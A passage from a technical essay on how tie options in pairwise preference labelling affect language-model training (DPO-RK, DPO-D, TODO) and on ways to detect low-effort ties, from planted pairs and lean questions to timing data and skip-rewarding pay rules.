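The simulation favors forced choice, however, because its observers always look at both images and never get tired or choose at random. Without a tie option, they report whichever image seems better, even if the impression is faint. The result is good evidence against half-votes for careful observers, but it can't show whether removing the tie option would help with careless observers.

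### Training on ties

Developers who train language models often discard close pairs. Chen and colleagues note that the team behind Meta's Llama 3 dropped pairs of similar responses, while the team behind Qwen2 paired only the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Both used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of r, DPO uses how much more likely the model has become to write a response than the reference model it started from:

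$$d = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training writes A, π_ref(A) is the reference model's probability, and β is a constant. Ordinary DPO pushes d up for every pair, so someone who includes a tied pair has to label one response as the winner, and the model then learns a difference that may not exist.

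Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with the Rao–Kupper formula (DPO-RK) or Davidson's (DPO-D). A win still pushes up the gap between the preferred response's reward and the other's, but a tie pulls that gap towards zero. To test this on translation, they had a model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure. They treated the best and worst versions as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie. To test it on summarization, they used a model trained with DPO to estimate the reward gap in each pair of summaries, then labelled the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt as a tie.

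Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse, which supports the usual practice of throwing them out. DPO-RK and DPO-D could use the same ties without making the results worse. Ties also kept the trained model closer to the reference model, even under ordinary DPO. Chen and colleagues report in the 2025 version of the paper that their methods improved on DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

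Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) used the Rao–Kupper formula in much the same way in *TODO*. Their ties came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the responses. In one pair, both responses to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois scored 8.5, but a widely used version of the dataset still marks one as the winner.

Guo and colleagues trained two language models on sets of 20,000 pairs, of which 0 to 30 percent were ties. TODO predicted preferences better than DPO on similar data and on a separate benchmark. But it also did better when the training set had no ties. The threshold in TODO's formula widens the gap required for a win to count as learned, which may help for reasons unrelated to ties.

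The largest claim comes from *When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 paper that lets labellers decline to choose and sorts the resulting ties into "both good" and "both bad". It reports that systems trained on properly modelled ties from small language models were better than those trained on forced choices from larger models or human experts. If so, adding a tie option may improve training more than using a better labeller. But the comparison changes the labeller, the answer format and the training method together, so it doesn't show how the human experts would have done with a tie option.

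| Method | Where the ties came from |
|---|---|
| DPO-RK and DPO-D | Close BLEURT scores, or small gaps estimated by a model |
| TODO | Equal GPT-4 scores |
| Liu and colleagues' training experiments | Labels from open-source language models |
| *When Labelers Stay Silent*, main comparison | Small language models that could decline to choose |

Liu and colleagues found that training with the tie formula beat training without it, but they named the lack of ties chosen by people as their main limitation. This limitation matters because these methods were mostly tested on ties between responses that a model had judged close, while people may also press "tie" to save effort when one response is clearly better.

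A low-effort tie can do a lot of damage in training. Under the settings Chen and colleagues used, careful raters would choose A 98 percent of the time on a pair whose gap has reached 4. With these settings, a low-effort tie on that pair pulls the gap down about 18 times as hard in DPO-RK as one more correct vote for A pushes it up, compared with about 3 times as hard in DPO-D. Davidson's formula, used in DPO-D, is therefore safer when some raters may not have read the responses, but a model trained with it also learns more slowly from honest ties.

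## Tests for low-effort ties and designs between forced and unforced choice

Whether to drop ties, model them or remove the tie option depends on how many ties come from low effort. A project can't tell from a single tie what caused it, but it can look for low effort across many ties by varying the interface, asking a follow-up question, planting pairs with known answers or recording how raters read. All four tests can mislead, so it is safer to run more than one.

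### Giving half the raters a tie option

The most direct way to test for low-effort ties is to give a random half of the raters a tie option and have everyone judge the same pairs. This experiment is most useful on pairs with an obvious winner, where it can show whether forcing a choice makes raters read the responses.

Suppose raters with a tie option pick the better response on 86 percent of these pairs, pick the worse one on 2 percent and tie on 12 percent. If raters without the option guess where they would have given low-effort ties, half of those guesses will be wrong and the error rate will rise to 8 percent. If they read the responses, the error rate will stay near 2 percent. With about 200 independent answers in each group, the experiment would detect the rise about four times in five. The experiment is much less informative on ordinary pairs, because guessing gives the same average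 result as counting each tie as half a vote for each response.

This reasoning assumes that a tie button affects only the people who press it. Parker and Schrift (2011) argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that an option to choose nothing can affect shoppers' decisions even when they don't select it. A tie button might likewise make raters ask whether a difference is large enough to report, while raters without one look for any difference that justifies a vote. The two groups could then disagree even on pairs that nobody would have called a tie.

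Raters may also drop out of the forced version. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) offered a "not sure" answer because earlier image tests had found that it reduced stress and fatigue. If frustrated raters quit when they have to choose, those who remain will be unusually patient and the forced version will look better than it is. The two versions should also match in every other way, since *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites strong evidence that the structure of a labelling task changes how people label hate speech.

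### Asking which way a rater leans

After a tie, the interface can ask which response the rater would choose if they had to. If these leans match known answers much more than half the time, the raters had preferences that they didn't report when they chose a tie. In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, the best guesses people gave after answering "don't know" were no better than chance.

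Paid raters may behave differently. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. On two, people who chose "don't know" again had no hidden knowledge, but workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did. Brown and Pope think that frequent attention checks had taught these workers to avoid errors. A correct lean may therefore come from a careful rater who feared making a mistake, but it may also come from a faint impression, like those behind Peirce's zero-confidence answers.

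Random leans are just as ambiguous. A rater who hasn't read the responses still can't say which is better when asked again, so their leans will look like those of a rater who found the responses equal. The test is therefore good at finding ties from raters who had some impression of which response was better, but it can miss ties from raters who didn't read the responses.

Many pairs have no known answer, but the same rater can judge them again days later with the responses swapped. Swapping exposes raters who always click on the left, but not those who always prefer the longer response. Slight preferences would match half the time if they were random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they matched 58.6 percent of the time, and reliably distinguishing that rate from chance would take about 260 repeated slight preferences.

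The follow-up question can also discourage ties. *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* compared telephone survey answers with administrative records and found strong evidence that people deny that a question applies to them to avoid follow-ups, though not always. People answered more accurately when the interviewer asked several of the opening questions before any follow-ups. Doing the same with response comparisons would make raters reread long responses. An easier solution is to ask a follow-up after every answer, or after a random tenth of them, so that raters can't avoid it by picking a winner.

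### Planting pairs with known answers

Identical pairs show how often raters choose "tie" when the responses don't differ, as in the taste tests, and pairs with an obvious winner show how often they choose it when they shouldn't. A project needs both, because a rater who always presses "tie" will pass every check that uses identical pairs.

The winner in a test pair should be obvious to anyone who has read both responses, but not at a glance. One way is to pair a good Python script with a copy in which an error near the end deletes the user's file. Hurried raters will pass the test if the error is too easy to spot, and careful raters will honestly report a tie if it is too subtle.

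A pair should be used to test for low-effort ties only after several careful people agree on the winner. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) similarly allows that an AI judge's tie may be right when one answer is only slightly better supported, but counts it as a failure when the gap is larger and human judges agree on a winner. In one check, two people who independently labelled 50 pairs gave the same preference on 49.

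*GenArena* (2026) ran an obvious-winner test on an AI judge of generated images, using pairs where people had found a clear winner. When the judge could answer "tie", it did so on nearly 40 percent of these pairs. Requiring it to choose raised its accuracy across all the pairs by 29 points, to 83.9 percent. If its other answers stayed the same, it chose correctly on about seven in ten of the pairs it had called ties.

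The researchers call this "Laziness Bias", but the judge may just have needed a larger difference before naming a winner. A person who calls an obvious pair a tie may also need a larger difference, or may lack the expertise to see the error.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) asked raters to compare two chatbot responses that contained advertising and choose one or a tie. As a check, raters also had to say which response placed the advertisement earlier and submit the advertisement's text. These questions have right answers even when there is no correct preference, but a rater can pass by finding the advertisement and ignoring everything else.

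### An estimate from the planted pairs

Suppose raters tie on 12 percent of obvious-winner pairs, 70 percent of identical pairs and 35 percent of ordinary pairs. Assume that raters who read both responses never tie on an obvious pair, that low effort is equally common on all pairs, and that it always ends in a tie. Low effort then accounts for 12 of the 35 points on ordinary pairs:

$$\text{low-effort share of ordinary ties} = \frac{0.12}{0.35} \approx 34\%$$

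Careful raters give the other 88 percent of answers. On identical pairs, their ties make up 58 percent of all answers, so they report a tie 66 percent of the time (58/88) and a false preference the rest of the time. On ordinary pairs, they tie 26 percent of the time. If they tie only on equal pairs, and recognise those as often as identical ones, then about 40 percent of ordinary pairs are equal (26/66). The raw tie rate of 35 percent is fairly close, but only because the low-effort ties nearly make up for the equal pairs that careful raters miss.

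The 34 percent can change a great deal if the assumptions are wrong.

| Low effort on ordinary pairs, compared with obvious ones | How often low effort ends in a tie | Low-effort share of ordinary ties |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | Always | 34% |
| Half as common | Always | 17% |
| One and a half times as common | Always | 51% |
| Twice as common | Always | 69% |
| Equally common | Half the time on both kinds of pair | 34% |
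| Equally common | Half the time on obvious pairs, always on ordinary ones | 69% |

Satisficing theory predicts more low effort on ordinary pairs than on obvious ones, because ordinary pairs are harder to judge. Hurried raters will also spot some obvious winners, so low effort should lead to a tie less often on obvious pairs. Both effects would make the 34 percent estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if careful raters sometimes tie on obvious pairs. If they do so 4 percent of the time, the low-effort share falls to 24 percent.

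If half of low-effort answers are ties on every kind of pair, the share stays at 34 percent, but low effort affects 24 percent of all answers instead of 12 percent. The other half are guesses that look like preferences. Raters named a winner on only 30 percent of the identical pairs, which limits how common such guesses can be.

The 12 percent is also subject to sampling error. If it comes from 200 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7.5 to 16.5 percent, which puts the low-effort share between 21 and 47 percent. The test is even less precise for one person. A rater who ties on 12 percent of obvious pairs in the long run has an 8 percent chance of giving no ties on the first 20.

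### Comparing the time with the text

Two 450-word stories take about three and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a rater who presses "tie" after 30 seconds has almost certainly not read both. The analyst should also check how long the same rater takes to pick winners, because removing the tie option won't fix the problem if those choices also take only 30 seconds.

Response time is only weak evidence of how carefully someone chose a tie. A quick tie can be right, for example when both responses refuse to answer, and a slow one may come from somebody who left the page open while doing something else. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, and people spent an average of 55 seconds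 on both right and wrong answers. However, slower workers were more accurate once the analysis allowed for other differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

How raters spend that time may be more informative. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other. Switching between the responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed, which the researchers interpret as indecision. These results concern agreement, not ties, but they suggest that a tie after several switches is probably honest. A tie is probably not honest if the rater never scrolled to the end of response B.

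### What the designs between the two formats cost

Several designs offer alternatives to a plain tie button or no tie option. They keep some record of indifference while also collecting a preference, or make a low-effort tie less rewarding.

| Design | Cost to an honest rater with no preference | Cost to a low-effort rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tie followed by a lean question | One more click | One more click, or none if the rater picks a winner instead |
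| Forced choice, then a chance to reject it | Naming a winner first | Two clicks |
| Strength scale with no midpoint | Reporting a slight preference that isn't there | One click |
| An explanation for every answer | Time to write | Time to invent a reason |
| Separate ratings and a preference | About twice the time | Several clicks |
| Pay that rewards honest skipping | Little, if the rater can skip | Lower expected pay |

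Most of these designs add clicks, but a rater can still save several minutes by not reading the responses. The designs are therefore better at recovering information from honest raters than at deterring careless ones.

### Lean questions and two-step choice

A lean question lets an honest rater report indifference and still record a faint impression. The analyst can use the tie, the lean or both. But if the question follows only ties, a low-effort rater has a reason to avoid it by picking a winner at random, and that guess is harder to detect than a low-effort tie.

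Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of extra work. In one of two versions of the task, workers who judged a figure wrong also had to supply the right one. In that version, they marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent instead of 66.

Consumer surveys often show several products and let people choose none, but a person who chooses none doesn't reveal which product they like best. *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006) studies a two-step design in which people first have to choose a product, then choose again with "none" among the options.

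Brazell and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that this can make estimates more precise. In two surveys, adding or removing "none" had little systematic effect on the odds of choosing one product over another, as Davidson's formula for ties assumes. People's use of "none" also depended more on how attractive the products were than on how hard the decision was. This is some evidence that people weren't choosing "none" to save effort, although comparing products in a survey takes much less reading than comparing two long AI responses.

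The two steps can measure different things. In *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people took their budget into account in the second answer but not in the first. Their model got 30 percent more statistical information from the two-step format than a standard model got from a single question. At that rate, a survey could reach the same precision with about 23 percent fewer tasks.

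A designer who borrows this method has to decide what to ask in the second question. "Would you use the response you chose?" identifies pairs in which both responses are bad, while "Is the difference large enough to matter?" identifies ties. Neither question can replace the other, and the same is true of the "both bad" and "tie" buttons.

### Strength scales and explanations

On a strength scale without a midpoint, raters with no preference have to call one response slightly better, and raters who haven't read either response can do the same. Discarding every "slightly better" answer removes many of these guesses but can also discard much of the data. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 29 of 75 answers (39 percent) were "slightly better".

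It is less wasteful to give slight preferences less weight. The repeat rates imply that a "much better" answer follows the person's underlying lean about 85 percent of the time and a "slightly better" answer about 71 percent. A standard way to combine independent votes weights each one by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.7, \qquad \ln\frac{0.71}{0.29} \approx 0.9$$

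By this rule, a slight preference should count about half as much as a strong one. The weights are rough because the test was small, so a project should estimate them from its own repeated pairs.

Explanations work best when every answer requires one. In the earlier piecework example, a rater could submit seven one-minute ties in the time of one careful choice. Requiring a 30-second explanation for both reduces that to five ties, while requiring one only for choices raises it to 7.5. If only ties need an explanation, a hurried rater can avoid it by guessing. Requiring one for every answer avoids favouring either ties or choices, but most of the incentive to skip the reading remains.

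*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares synthetic speech in Indian languages, uses another way to make a tie take as much work as choosing a model. Raters choose a model, "Both Good" or "Both Bad", and the interface locks that answer. Whichever they chose, they then judge the same pair on six more detailed aspects. The lock keeps them from changing their overall choice to fit these later judgments.

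### Separate ratings with a preference question

*SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that picks out one sound, such as a guitar or a barking dog, from a recording. To compare it with other models, raters heard two extracted versions side by side and rated each from 1 to 5. They also said which version they preferred, and this answer can separate versions with equal ratings.

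Shi and colleagues report better agreement between raters with this format than with ratings alone or preferences alone, measured by Gwet's AC2, but don't give the values. Adding the preference question widened the average gap between the two ratings by about 0.15 points. They describe the wider gap as greater sensitivity, but raters may also have adjusted their scores to match the preference they were about to give.

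The combined format took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for a preference alone, so a fixed budget covers half as many items. If agreement stayed the same, this would make the margin of error for the preferences about 41 percent wider, so the ratings have to be useful enough to justify the loss of precision.

Shi and colleagues wanted to ask for a preference every time because they worried that if the question appeared only after equal ratings, raters would give unequal ones to avoid it. They didn't test this. But their published instructions tell raters that the question will follow equal ratings, so some raters may have expected a tie to bring extra work. The question also offered "Can't decide" as an answer, so it wasn't strictly a forced choice.

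Ratings without a direct comparison seem to lose information. Zhao and colleagues also collected separate ratings of the Chinese paintings. When they converted these into wins and ties for the same pairs, at least four of the five experts agreed on 52.7 percent of pairs, versus 65.6 percent for direct comparisons. This supports asking for a preference as well as ratings.

### Paying raters to skip honestly

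Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed an alternative to flat rates that makes it worthwhile for workers to skip questions when unsure. The employer hides a few questions with known answers among the rest and bases a bonus on them. The bonus starts at a set amount. Skipping one of these questions leaves it unchanged, a correct answer multiplies it by 1/T, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

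T is the minimum confidence the employer wants a worker to have before answering. If a worker is right with probability p, answering multiplies the expected bonus by p/T, so it raises the expected bonus only if p is greater than T. In Shah and Zhou's example, T is one half and there are three hidden questions. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents.

They proved that this is the only rule that rewards honest answering and skipping in this way while paying the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers are all wrong. In their example, a worker who skips everything gets 10 cents, and one who guesses at random between two options also averages 10 cents. If the employer instead paid a separate reward for each question, both would average 40 cents.

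Shah and Zhou tested the rule on nine tasks, such as recognising images and transcribing speech, with 35 workers per task for each payment method. Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they answered than workers paid a fixed rate per correct answer, and the total cost was similar or lower. Majority votes were also usually more accurate, even though some workers had skipped questions. The researchers call the experiments preliminary.

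The rule needs some changes for comparisons. With only two responses, a rater's best guess is always at least 50 percent likely to be right, so skipping can raise expected pay only if T is above 50 percent. If T is 75 percent, expected pay depends on the number of hidden pairs as follows.

| Hidden pairs | Skips everything | Guesses everything | Reads everything and is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
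| 3 | 42% of the maximum | 12.5% | 86% |
| 10 | 6% | 0.1% | 60% |

With three hidden pairs, a rater can skip everything and still collect 42 percent of the maximum bonus, which may be attractive if reading takes hours. Ten hidden pairs nearly remove that option, but a careful rater then loses the whole bonus 40 percent of the time.

The proof also assumes that each worker's confidence is fixed. But a low-effort rater chooses whether to do the reading needed to become confident, so the bonus has to be large enough to pay for that time. Beck and colleagues offered a 75-pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers and found no meaningful improvement. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or that the workers were already doing their best.

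The hidden pairs must have a right answer, so the rule can't reward an honest preference between two good poems. A rater with unusual taste would lose money for reporting it. Raters also earn nothing extra for recognising that two responses are equal. An employer could fix the second problem by making "tie" and "skip" separate options and counting "tie" as the correct answer on identical pairs.

### Matching the design to the purpose

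Ranking models takes many votes, so a short form with "A", "B", "tie" and "both bad" makes sense. Asking a follow-up question after a random tenth of all answers, and including some planted pairs, would help estimate how common low-effort answers are without slowing down every vote. The site should also publish two rankings, one that drops ties and one that counts them as half-votes.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* did a similar check on arena votes and found that counting ties generally reduced the margins between models. In a tenth of the model pairs with enough votes, at least about 23 percent of votes were ties. At that rate, counting each tie as half a vote for each model cuts a 20-point lead to about 15 points. If the order of two models depends on how the site counts ties, the votes don't clearly establish which is better.

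Reward models benefit from more information about each pair, including how strong the preference is. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) suggests that many ties in one part of a dataset may mean that the responses there deserve similar rewards. This supports keeping a tie option alongside several grades of preference, and requiring the same amount of explanation for every choice so that a tie doesn't save any writing. For the most important pairs, collecting judgments from several raters can show whether they share the indifference.

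The planted pairs can also make training more robust. If the Rao–Kupper formula allows for low-effort ties on 12 percent of pairs, a tie on a pair with a gap of 4 counts as probably careless. With the threshold used earlier, the downward effect of such a tie on the gap is then less than 5 times the upward effect of a correct vote, instead of about 18 times. A tie between close responses keeps most of its influence.

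A form for finding prompts on which both responses fail needs an absolute judgment. The two-step design is efficient for this, because if the rater wouldn't use the better response, neither response is good enough. Rating each response separately also works but takes longer. "Cannot judge" and "both bad" need separate buttons so that pairs the rater couldn't assess aren't counted as failures. Low effort does less harm here than in ranking, because an expert can reread the flagged prompts and discard the false alarms, but this review misses failures that hurried raters never flagged.
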